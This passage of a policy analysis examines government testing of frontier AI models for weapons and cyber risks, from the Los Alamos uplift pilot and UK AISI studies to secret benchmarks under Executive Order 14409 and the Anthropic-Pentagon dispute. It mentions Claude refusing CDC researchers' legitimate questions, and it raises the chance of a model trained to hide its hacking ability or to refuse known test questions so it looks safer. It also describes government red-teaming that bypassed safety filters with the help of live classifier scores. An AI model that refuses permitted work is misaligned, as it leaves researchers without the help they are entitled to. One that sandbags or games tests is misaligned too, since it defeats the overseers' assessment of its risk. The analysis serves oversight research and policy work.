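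OpenAI (2024) planned to use GPT-4o, which could take in speech and images as well as text, so a participant unsure about the equipment could point a camera at it and ask. The possible tasks were standard ones, such as putting foreign genetic material into a cell, growing cells and separating them in a centrifuge. These would stand in for more complex work that could also be used to make a weapon. The researchers would measure how much GPT-4o improved both experts' and novices' accuracy and chances of finishing the tasks.

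Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024) argued that the Department of Energy was well suited to such studies because of its "unique data, leadership computing and workforce". President Biden's executive order on AI had given the department's laboratories a role in evaluating leading models.

The results appeared in December 2025, 17 months after the announcement. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller study than OpenAI had planned. It had no expert group, and its ten participants were Los Alamos employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned five to use ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five to use the internet alone.

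The team had dropped voice and video by then. In preliminary runs, volunteers found the voice version of ChatGPT distracting and mostly used text instead. The model's answers also repeatedly described equipment features that did not exist. Its instructions included pressing a red button on machines that had none, so often that the team called the fault the "red-button problem". Switching to o1 seemed to fix this, though some participants complained that its long answers slowed them down.

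The task took three days. Participants had to insert a piece of DNA into *E. coli* bacteria, get the bacteria to produce proinsulin (which the body turns into insulin), and prepare a sample so that a laboratory instrument could detect the proinsulin. Anyone who failed could try a second time. An expert helped participants who were stuck, for example by suggesting how to ask the model another question, without giving away the next step.

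| Result | ChatGPT o1 and internet (5 people) | Internet only (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Finished all three days at the first attempt | 3 | 1 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 | 3 |
| Instrument confirmed proinsulin | 3 | 2 |

The ChatGPT group did better on every measure, but with ten people this means very little. Five participants produced confirmed proinsulin. If ChatGPT had made no difference, random assignment would still have put at least three of the five in the ChatGPT group half the time. The first-attempt result looks more impressive, but chance alone would produce a result at least as favourable to ChatGPT about one time in four.

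Romero-Severson and colleagues acknowledge that the study was too small for statistical significance and call the results consistent with uplift. Five months earlier, Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025) had made the stronger claim that the findings "show ways AI can uplift the skills of novice actors". The observations show how people used the model, but the numerical results do not establish that it made them more skilled.

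The task was also too easy. Three of the five people without ChatGPT finished it, perhaps partly because of the expert's help, so the model had little room to make a difference. For later studies, the researchers recommend a task that almost nobody can finish unaided. They would also divide it into independent segments, so that someone who fails one can still try the next. This would show whether a model helps and with which segments.

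The researchers go further and argue that uplift studies should not aim for statistical significance, because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation. They prefer detailed observations of how participants use a model and where they go wrong. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues partly supports this view, since its results were consistent with a wide range of effects even with 153 participants. But to decide whether a model is dangerous, a developer needs an estimate of how much more often people succeed with it than without it, which these observations alone cannot provide.

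Their rule of thumb for the size of a study reflects the same interest in rare events. An attacker with only a 1 per cent chance of giving up after each failure would make about 100 attempts on average, so help that works only once in 100 tries would still matter. For such an attacker, the rule sets a minimum of 100 people in the group with the model, far more than the pilot's five.

The red-button problem may be the pilot's most useful result. It led the researchers to suggest that models are weakest at helping novices operate real equipment, and that developers could limit misuse by having models refuse to give detailed instructions for common laboratory machines. Such refusals would also block students who need those instructions for legitimate work. And because o1 was much better than its predecessor at describing equipment, developers can't count on the weakness to last.

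By the time the results came out, o1 was a year old and OpenAI had released GPT-5. Romero-Severson and colleagues accept that nobody can repeat such a study for every new model. They propose a few large trials, perhaps run by a consortium, to find the exact points at which a model helps. Researchers could then build automated tests for those points and run them on each release.

Los Alamos paid for the pilot from its own research fund, though OpenAI supplied the models and some technical help. Its results are therefore somewhat more independent than most evidence on chemical and biological uplift, which comes from developers.

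### The US centre and its task force

The Los Alamos pilot was a single study, whereas CAISI tests models regularly. It announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft, and xAI*, CAISI has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities.

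In slides from March 2026, NIST (2026) describes what such agreements allow. The centre gets privileged access to models before and after release, and can share its results confidentially to help the developer improve its safeguards. The developer also waives its terms of service, so testers can attack those safeguards without breaking a contract. An independent researcher who did this without permission might lose her account.

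Much of the government's weapons expertise lies in other departments, and in November 2024 the centre set up a task force to bring it in. NIST announced the task force, called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. The Pentagon, the Energy Department, Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency, were among the founding members. The Pentagon's members included the National Security Agency, and the Energy Department brought in ten national laboratories.

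By May 2026, people from more than ten agencies were taking part. The members are supposed to contribute experts and facilities, and to work together on new tests and red teaming. The remit covers nuclear and radiological risks as well as chemical and biological ones. The centre passes the findings to security agencies for use in their own work.

The arrangement appeals to developers because one agreement can give them access to many kinds of specialist. A chemist from a defence laboratory can judge a model's answer without the company having to negotiate with the Pentagon. It should also reduce duplication, since several agencies can learn from the same test. It is hard to say how well the arrangement works in practice, because NIST's announcement and slides describe the task force's members and goals but give no chemical or biological results.

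On 5 May 2026 the centre announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which brought more of the leading US developers into pre-deployment testing. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described a sharp change in an administration that had put rapid innovation first. But the agreements gave the government no veto. NIST described their purpose as sharing information and encouraging "voluntary product improvements".

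The Commerce Department removed the announcement within a week. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reports that the link first led to an error message and later to the centre's website. Neither the department nor the White House gave Reuters an immediate explanation. The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details of Microsoft, Google, and xAI* cautions that the removal did not necessarily mean the government had cancelled the programme. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* discusses the removal in the context of a struggle between the Commerce Department, the intelligence agencies and officials close to industry over who should control AI policy.

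In June the Office of Senator Budd (2026) released a letter about reports that the centre had been ordered to stop publishing its findings. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal, says officials expected the centre to keep testing models internally. Developers would lose little from such an order, because they receive their results in confidence.

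### The UK institute's findings

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has published more about biology. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, brings together two years of tests on more than 30 models. Until then, AISI had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. It decided to publish because it thought the public needed evidence on how quickly the models were improving.

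One study concerned viral recovery, which means recreating a virus from scratch. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that non-experts with AI models were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol as those with only the internet. AISI tested this capability in a real laboratory. Its internal studies also found that novices with a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that models were significantly more helpful than PhD-level experts when an experiment went wrong.

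The fivefold increase is more alarming if the starting rate is high. If 2 per cent of non-experts could write a feasible protocol with the internet alone, about 10 per cent could do so with a model. If the starting rate were 15 per cent, the model would raise it to around 75 per cent. Both would be serious for a dangerous virus, but in the second case most people who tried would get past this step.

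The UK results concern writing a feasible protocol, while the trial by Hong and colleagues tested bench work, and about 95 per cent of its novices with AI models failed to complete the core tasks. Both findings can hold, because someone can write a feasible protocol and still fail at the bench. The UK finding that novices "can" succeed with a model also does not show how many did, or how many would have succeeded without it. The Hong trial is better evidence on whether mid-2025 models made an average novice competent, while the UK results are a reason for concern about the planning stage and about people who persist.

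The result on troubleshooting may matter most. Experiments fail frequently, and a beginner without an experienced colleague often cannot tell why. A model that diagnoses faults better than a specialist would replace part of the training a weapon builder would otherwise need. Developers cannot simply block this help, because honest students would benefit from it in the same way.

The institute also tests safeguards. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a summary of the same work, says that safeguards are improving but vary between companies, and that the institute had found a way to bypass them on every system it had tested. In May 2026, the AI Security Institute announced a collaboration with Microsoft on dangerous capabilities and safeguards, on the same day that CAISI announced its own agreement with the company.

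### Government testers and Anthropic's filters

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes in unusual detail what the company gave government testers. The two institutes examined several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that screen for attempts to get round Claude's safeguards. Anthropic had added them to Claude Opus 4 mainly to stop the model from helping with biological and similar weapons. Over a year, the collaboration grew from occasional consultation into continuous testing before and after release.

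Anthropic let the testers try prototypes of the filters before deploying them. It also supplied models with different levels of protection, from none to the full set. Testers could find a request that produced harmful help from an unprotected model, then see which layer of protection stopped it.

Anthropic also gave the testers documents that it would not give the public. These explained how the safeguards fit together, what their known weaknesses were, and exactly what the company's policy prohibited. The testers could therefore concentrate on the most likely weak points and avoid rediscovering ones the company already knew about.

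Anthropic showed the testers the classifier's scores as they worked. An ordinary user learns only that a filter has blocked a request, but a tester who sees the score also learns how close the request came to getting through, and so can learn from every failed attempt. Real attackers don't have the scores, so the tests may make the filters look weaker than they would be against most criminals. But an attacker could still find the same weaknesses through luck or patience.

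The institutes found a range of weaknesses, some of which would have let through many kinds of harmful requests. Anthropic fixed some of the weaknesses individually, but one was serious enough that the company restructured its safeguards. The testers also built software that could search for further weaknesses automatically, and they questioned Anthropic's assumptions about what evidence it needed and how quickly it could respond to an attack.

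Anthropic found that testers discovered subtler faults when they had deeper access, and that a long partnership was more productive than a single test. Its engineers were in touch with the testers daily at critical times. Anthropic considers its public rewards for reporting faults a useful complement because they attract many varied reports, while specialist teams are better at finding complex problems.

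Anthropic is the only source for most of this, and it had reasons to present the partnership as a success. It does not say how many weaknesses the institutes found, how serious most of them were or how long they took to fix. Its admission that it had to redesign its safeguards is more convincing than its general praise, because the admission is unflattering.

CAISI and UK AISI gave far more detailed feedback than the NNSA gave Anthropic about its models. Because the failures they found were not classified, they could show engineers exactly how a filter had failed, and the engineers could repair it and ask for another test. Nuclear specialists may have more knowledge that a company cannot get elsewhere, but the company can act on much less of it.

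### DualChem and the value of unseen questions

DualChem, the chemistry test that Scale AI released in October 2026, came out of a research agreement with CAISSI announced in February 2025. Its 600 questions cover subjects such as molecular design and methods of synthesis. They are realistic questions that an honest chemist might ask but whose answers could also serve a harmful purpose, whereas earlier tests consisted mostly of plainly harmful requests.

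Scale ran about 30 leading models on the 600-question test. FedScoop reports that they generally answered about 50 per cent of the questions correctly, and that the best reached about 67 per cent. Chance can move a score on a test of this length by about four percentage points either way, so it does not explain the gap between the typical and the best models. Scale also wanted to learn how much a novice could gain from a model, but a test that only models take cannot measure this directly, because a novice may not know which questions to ask.

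Scale's researchers found the models' judgement more surprising than their knowledge. The models often rated a question's danger differently from the experts. Even when a model identified a question's harmful uses, it usually answered. That is not always a mistake, because most people who ask such questions have good reasons. But the researchers had expected models to refuse more often when a question carried high risk and little benefit, and they found no such pattern. A model that cannot make this distinction will either help too many attackers or refuse too many chemists doing legitimate work.

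Max Fenkell, who leads Scale's policy work, told FedScoop that governments need their own tests because models learn widely distributed ones. A developer may unintentionally train a model on questions and answers that are on the internet. Suppose a model can properly answer half of the 600 questions but has also memorised the answers to 100 of them. It will get those 100 right and half of the other 500, for a total of 350, or 58 per cent instead of 50, so the government would overestimate its ability.

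Underestimating a model's danger would be worse than overestimating it. A developer that knew the test questions could train its model to refuse them, which would make the model look safer without making it any safer on other questions. A government that has to rely on companies' cooperation can use questions the developer hasn't seen to check safety claims for itself.

DualChem's questions are private but not classified. A trained chemist can work out the answers from open sources, and Scale could write new questions if these leaked, whereas a leaked nuclear weapons secret can't be replaced. The law also restricts who may read classified questions, but Scale can choose whom to trust with its own. This let Scale test about 30 models from different developers, which would have been much harder if the questions could only run on a secret network.

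Secrecy of either kind makes a test harder to criticise. Outside chemists cannot check whether all 600 DualChem questions are sensible or whether the answer key is right. Scale could solve this by showing the questions to a few independent reviewers under a confidentiality agreement. Reviewers of a classified test would need clearances.

### How much of this testing relied on secrets

None of the published results clearly required classified knowledge. The table's judgement on each test is based on the tasks and who took part.

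| Test | Main expertise | Use of secret knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos pilot | Standard laboratory biology and experience in running studies | No sign of any |
| UK AISI's biology studies | Virology and laboratory skill | Probably little, though secret assessments may have guided the choice of tasks |
| Tests of Anthropic's filters | Skill in attacking AI systems | Probably little |
| DualChem | Doctoral-level chemistry | None in the answers, but perhaps some in the government's advice on risks |
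| CAISSI's tests with TRAINS members | Weapons and intelligence expertise from several agencies | Possible, since the 2026 agreements allow classified testing |

UK AISI's case is uncertain because it belongs to a government with its own weapons scientists. The UK government said in February 2025 that the institute would work with Dstl, whose staff can read threat assessments that university researchers cannot. Their advice could improve a test considerably without being visible in the published result. For example, a researcher might choose one laboratory task over another on their advice and give an ordinary scientific reason for the choice.

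Outsiders know least about the tests most likely to use classified knowledge, so they can't tell from the published record how much that knowledge adds to chemical and biological testing. A good university with enough money could have done most of the published work. Hong and colleagues ran a laboratory trial with 15 times as many people as the one at Los Alamos.

A university would have had more difficulty getting the same access. Anthropic gave the two institutes unprotected models, a list of known weaknesses and live scores, a combination that would be very useful to a criminal or a competitor. A company can more easily trust government testers with this material because they face heavy penalties for leaks and do not sell a rival product. Private evaluators can earn some of the same trust, as METR has with several developers. For much of chemistry and biology, then, a government's position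 as a trusted outsider may be more useful to a developer than its classified knowledge.

That conclusion applies best to the people considered in these studies, who are mostly novices. None of the published tests measured whether a model could help a state improve an existing weapons programme. Anthropic had been less certain about this than it wanted to be because information was restricted.

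## When results and standards are secret

Outsiders can't read the method of a classified test, redo the arithmetic or run a larger study, as they can with a published trial such as the one at Los Alamos. They can't see the questions, so they can't judge whether an attacker would ask anything similar. They don't know how the testers scored the answers or what score counts as dangerous. Often they never learn the result, and sometimes they don't know that a test took place.

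The developer may know little more than the public. The NNSA gave Anthropic only metrics and guidance, which the company did not publish. Anthropic's engineers therefore can't point out when a tester has misread an answer, or when a fault in the test software has made the model look weaker than it is.

Some of this secrecy protects content that would help an attacker, such as the test questions, the model's useful answers and the weapons data used for scoring. The government makes a separate choice when it keeps secret whether it tested a model, when it did so and what it decided. Knowing the date on which the NNSA tested a version of Claude would not help a criminal build a bomb. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that some technical detail should stay classified, but argues that the existence, length and outcome of a review should not.

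### Executive Order 14409

The best-documented dispute over a secret standard concerns Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order's classified benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, not help with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The order is still a useful comparison because its published text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), sets out who makes the secret decisions.

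The order gave three departments 60 days to develop the benchmark and decide what result makes a model a "covered frontier model". The departments were the Treasury, the Department of War (acting through the National Security Agency, or NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (acting through CISA, its cybersecurity agency). The NSA spies on foreign communications and helps protect the government's secret networks. The three departments had to consult White House officials and NIST, the parent body of CAISI.

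The NSA director makes the determination after consulting CISA, the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and others. Developers can't opt out of this step. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, warned that the NSA decides "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest" (Breaking Defense, 2026). The agency could presumably test a model already on sale without asking the developer, as the GAO did with four chatbots, but it needs the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased one.

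Cooperation is voluntary, and the order rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence. A developer may ask whether a model under development meets the definition. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". The developer may also help choose those partners, which might include companies that run critical infrastructure and want to find weaknesses in their systems before attackers do. The public may wait longer than 30 days, because that period comes before the limited release to partners.

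Officials are to share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". The order doesn't specify who decides what is appropriate, but Senator Budd's office, in its letter, interprets it as giving that power to the NSA director. A developer could therefore learn that its model is covered without learning why, or never learn the result.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for Congress, notes that the order doesn't define a covered frontier model. It also warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks. The public can't check for the last two problems without knowing the criteria and how long the reviews take.

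### The unpublished framework

An official told Semafor that the White House had finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline (*White House silent on public release of its AI framework*). Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen its details before officials briefed companies on 4 August. The officials said at that meeting that they would not publish the framework, though they planned a public event to promote it. The White House gave no reason when Semafor asked for one (*White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*). People in the industry worried that companies outside the meeting would not volunteer for a review they knew so little about.

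Only fragments of the framework are public. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), companies can submit closed models, whose weights they keep private, for review under agreed security terms. The framework does not restrict open models after their release. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A coalition from the left and right called on officials to publish the framework.

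The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic facts that were unknown, including which models it covers and who has access to it. It appears not to have been released by early December.

Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review, or even disclose that one took place. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, volunteered that his company had submitted GPT-6 Astra and called the process "productive", which doesn't tell the public what the reviewers found. Voluntary announcements can also mislead. If the government reviews ten models and finds serious problems in four, and only the developers of the other six announce their reviews, the public sees only the six good results.

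Secrecy matters more if developers can't safely refuse. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the company disabled them for all customers. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the framework is now voluntary in name only, although it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute also called the arrangement a de facto licensing regime.

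A developer that fears the consequences of refusing has to meet a standard it may not have read. De Mooy adds that nobody has defined when the 30 days begin, what would justify an extension or what happens when the period ends. She proposes that a model's release should go ahead after a fixed period unless the government names the law under which it wants to hold the model back.

### Mythos and the classified systems

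In June 2026 an unnamed US official told the Associated Press that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had used Mythos to look for weaknesses in highly secure government computer systems. The model found some within hours, according to the account carried by NDTV. The exercise was part of Project Glasswing, an Anthropic programme to help companies secure critical software.

No company could have run this test alone. Anthropic can measure a model's hacking skill on ordinary software or on practice networks it builds itself. But breaking into a classified system without the government's permission would be a crime, and interpreting the results requires people with security clearances.

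The official cautioned that finding a vulnerability within hours did not mean the model could exploit it in that time. A flaw may be unreachable from outside, or other defences may stop an attacker who uses it. Senator Mark Warner had given a much more alarming account at a public hearing on 11 June, saying that the tool had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours and naming the head of the NSA, General Joshua Rudd, as his source.

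The two accounts differ on how great the danger is, and the public cannot tell which is more accurate. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment. The official's version is safer to rely on because the official claimed less and distinguished finding flaws from using them, but it still comes from a single anonymous source.

Even that version omits the number of systems and flaws, the severity of the flaws and any comparison with other tools, all of which a reader would need to judge uplift. In a letter opposing the restrictions on Anthropic's models, more than 100 cybersecurity experts and company leaders called the Mythos models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but not uniquely so. If another model would have found the same weaknesses, the exercise revealed more about the security of the government's systems than about what Mythos can do.

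The government had good reason not to identify the flaws, at least until it had fixed them. But it could have said whether the model broke into any system, without naming the system or the flaw. That would have shown whether Warner or the official was wrong.

### Outside checks on the NSA

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA director helps set the standard and also decides which models meet it. Without outside validation, no independent expert can catch a mistake. Other agencies help write the benchmark, but they all belong to the same administration.

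Mistakes are easy to make in a benchmark. If one task depends on a program that is not installed on the test computer, every model will fail that task and look safer than it is. Users of a public test would probably notice and complain, but when the test is secret, the same few people who made the mistake have to find it.

The NSA also has its own interest in models that are good at hacking, because it breaks into foreign computer systems as well as defending American ones. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) reports that the agency's deputy director wants access to all models but did not disclose which companies take part. The NSA might prefer a low threshold if it wants more models, and an administration might prefer a high one to speed up releases. There is no evidence that either preference has affected the benchmark, but outsiders cannot rule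 it out.

Liu proposes that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors. These are research institutions that contractors run for the government. She names four candidates with experience in AI and cybersecurity:

- the National Security Engineering Center, run by the non-profit MITRE
- the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses
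- MIT's Lincoln Laboratory
- the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University

These centres already have defence contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision. Liu compares this arrangement with FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services. She accepts that another assessor would add time and cost, which could be difficult in a review of at most 30 days.

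The centres would be less independent of the government than of the industry. As the Congressional Research Service explains in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026), they rely on federal support and must have a long-term relationship with the agency that sponsors them. The NSA sponsors the centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses, so that centre would be a poor choice for checking the NSA. Another agency could choose and pay the assessor, and guarantee the assessor's right to report disagreements. With those changes the proposal would be a real improvement, because many benchmark errors are technical and a competent assessor would have no reason to hide them.

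Foreign institutes could offer a second opinion, but the White House has asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until the US government has tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Anthropic did not give Mythos 5.1 to UK AISI. UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, so the request can delay such checks but has not ended them. In the United States, CAISSI has stopped publishing its research, the Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

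The auditors promised under a later White House agreement would not fill this gap, because they could approve a company's safeguards without learning whether the NSA's benchmark works. Six companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that these auditors are to assess the companies' own controls, and that the agreement provides for no government-appointed auditor or common testing method.

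### Reasons to keep a standard secret

The usual defence of secrecy is that publishing a test would spoil it and help people who intend harm. This argument is convincing for the test questions. Models could learn published questions in advance, which is why Scale kept DualChem's questions private. Publishing a question about a real weakness in a government network would also show attackers where to look.

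Whether to publish the pass mark is harder to decide. A developer that knew the mark might adjust a model to score just below it, and an attacker might work out which skills the NSA fears most. But if the questions stay secret, a developer can't lower the score by training the model on specific questions. It would have to make the model worse at hacking in general, which would reduce the danger, or train it to hide its ability, which the testers should be looking for anyway.

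There are precedents for publishing a threshold. De Mooy points out that US export controls have long used public limits, such as the length of an encryption key, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. The comparison is imperfect because anyone can read a key length from a product's specifications, but a model's hacking ability can only be measured by testing. A developer would learn almost nothing from a pass mark of 70 on a secret test, and a detailed description of the tasks would reveal part of the test.

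De Mooy proposes publishing which kinds of capability lead to designation and what standard of evidence applies, along with a simple screen to warn developers that a review is likely. One possible screen is the amount of computing used in training, for which earlier US rules set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. She acknowledges that this is a poor measure of danger, because more efficient methods and later training can make a model more capable without taking it over the threshold. But the screen only has to tell developers when to expect a review.

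The argument for secrecy is weakest for the decision on whether a model is covered. Announcing that one is might alert criminals to it, but developers often publicise their models' abilities themselves. Anthropic had already publicised Mythos's hacking abilities when it explained why it was limiting access.

The case for keeping the standard secret is stronger for nuclear weapons, because a description of what makes a model dangerous could reveal which step in making a weapon is hardest. Disclosing that the NNSA tested a particular model before release, and whether it asked for changes, would be much less risky.

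### What partial disclosure would reveal

A government that can't publish a whole test can still publish part of the record or let someone else examine it.

| Disclosure | What an outsider could conclude | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The verdict without the questions | The government tested this model and reached this decision | Whether the test was any good |
| A cleared independent reviewer | Someone outside the test considered its questions and scoring sound, or did not | Whether the reviewer was competent and free to disagree |
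| A classified report to Congress | Elected members had the chance to object | What the report contained and whether anyone examined it closely |
| An unclassified summary | How many models the government reviewed, how long it took and how often it restricted a release | Whether few restrictions mean safe models or an easy test |

Publishing only the verdict reveals the least, but readers have to take it on trust. In December 2026 the NSA called new discoveries by AI companies, together with possible advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat" to systems that protect important information. The NSA and two other government bodies said in a joint statement that recent advances in AI did "not present an immediate and widespread threat" to encryption. Both statements can be true if the danger is serious but some way off. Without the evidence, a bank deciding how quickly to replace its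 systems can't tell how far off the danger is.

CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*, which reported the two statements, also covered Anthropic's announcement of a method by which quantum computers might attack even newer kinds of encryption. An outside group that assesses research in the field was able to comment that such threats are largely hypothetical for now, but nobody can offer a similar assessment of a score on the NSA's benchmark.

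A reviewer with a security clearance could judge a secret test without revealing its content. If the reviewer rechecked 50 randomly chosen answers and found no scoring errors, the rule of three would put the error rate below about 6 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. The reviewer could publish that figure and say whether the questions covered the most important risks. The public would have more reason to believe a reviewer who had the right to publish disagreements and whom the tested agency could not dismiss.

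A report to Congress gives the information to people who can hold hearings, change the law or cut a budget. Its value to everyone else depends on what members do with it. A senator who describes secret findings in a sentence, as Warner did with Mythos, may leave out the qualifications. Several senators have had to write to the administration for basic information about the framework, so even Congress is not assured of being informed. De Mooy would require unclassified summaries for Congress, and would require that Congress or an inspector general be notified if the reviewers fail to report.

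An annual public summary would end selective announcements, because readers could compare the number of reviews with the number companies had advertised. It would reveal less about the quality of the tests. If officials reviewed 20 models and restricted none, the models might all have been safe or the threshold might have been too high. De Mooy also wants prompt public notice, with reasons, whenever a review leads to a restriction. Over time, these notices would help readers distinguish between the two explanations.

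The NNSA could publish a verdict and an annual summary without revealing anything about weapons design. Finding a cleared reviewer would be much harder, because most Americans qualified to check a nuclear test work for the agency or at Los Alamos, Livermore or Sandia, which are federally funded research centres that it sponsors. British weapons scientists could be an alternative, since the United States has shared some weapons data with Britain under a 1958 agreement. But both governments would have to agree, and the White House now wants American testers to see new models first.

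## What happens when government access is withdrawn or weakened

A developer can't replace the NNSA the way it can replace a virologist who drops out of a biology test, because the government decides who may read Restricted Data. A weapons designer who left Los Alamos for a private testing firm would bring her experience, but she would need the government's permission to use Restricted Data in her new job. A political dispute or a budget cut can therefore completely stop the testing of a commercial model for nuclear risks. The developer can also stop it, since the tests are voluntary.

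An interruption in government access does little harm at first, because the developer still has its old test results and its classifier. But those results are for models it will soon replace. Anthropic described its partnership with the NNSA as current in its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. By the end of November, Anthropic had introduced at least nine more models.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

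The dispute that put the partnership at risk was over usage restrictions on Claude, not nuclear testing. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon was planning to add Claude to its GenAI.mil platform. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans.

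Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such weapons and that the law had not caught up with AI's surveillance capabilities. The Pentagon replied that the law and its own policies already restricted both uses, so it saw no need for written limits, according to CBS News' *Pentagon formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Officials also thought arguing over individual cases with a private company would be unworkable.

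On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and shut it out of military work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

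Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump directed every federal agency to stop using its technology, with six months to phase it out, and Hegseth announced the "supply chain risk" label. Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* describes this as a penalty usually reserved for companies from hostile countries, such as China's Huawei. Formal notice followed on 4 March.

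The president's order applied to the NNSA, but the Pentagon's label did not apply to it directly. Testing Claude requires running it, so an order to stop "all use" of Anthropic's technology on its face covers safety tests too. FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash* reports that the State Department, the health department and the agency that manages federal purchasing began removing Claude at once. Salem reported that the Energy Department was more cautious and was still reviewing its contracts a week later.

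The label may still have affected the national laboratories indirectly. Contractors run most of them, and several also work for the Pentagon. Hegseth had declared that no contractor doing business with the military could have any commercial activity with Anthropic. *Can your lab still use Claude?* (Buntz, 2026) described federally funded laboratories that did not know whether they could keep using the model without risking their government work. Such a laboratory had a reason to stop testing Claude even if the Energy Department allowed it.

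### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. By April, a judge in California had temporarily blocked the wider ban, while an appeals court in Washington had refused to suspend the Pentagon's exclusion. Anthropic was therefore barred from Pentagon contracts but could keep working with other agencies, MeriTalk reported. The president's order thus probably stopped being a legal obstacle to the NNSA's tests within about six weeks.

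The final rulings followed the same pattern.

| | California district court, 27 August | Washington appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law at issue | A military procurement law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who might cause the harm, under that law | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Decision on the label | Unlawful | Lawful, by two votes to one |
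| Main practical effect | Blocks the wider ban, including several agencies' measures | Lets the Pentagon keep Anthropic out of its contracts |

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it. The government had given its whole rationale in a four-page memorandum and had conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that her order left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

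The appeals court thought the Pentagon's concern about reliability was reasonable. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's fear of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during a military operation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she read the second law as requiring malicious intent too.

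The agency was probably the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. In 2025 it was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Scientists who study dangerous diseases are likely to ask the kind of question a biology filter is meant to block. If such a filter caused the refusals, the government used a safeguard against weapons uplift as part of its case against Anthropic. Other developers could take this as a reason to weaken their own safeguards.

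According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November. The California injunction still covers the other agencies' measures, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

### Whether the NNSA kept testing Claude

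A court can allow an agency to work with a company, but the agency may still not want to. The NNSA may have resumed its tests in April, continued them quietly throughout, or let them lapse.

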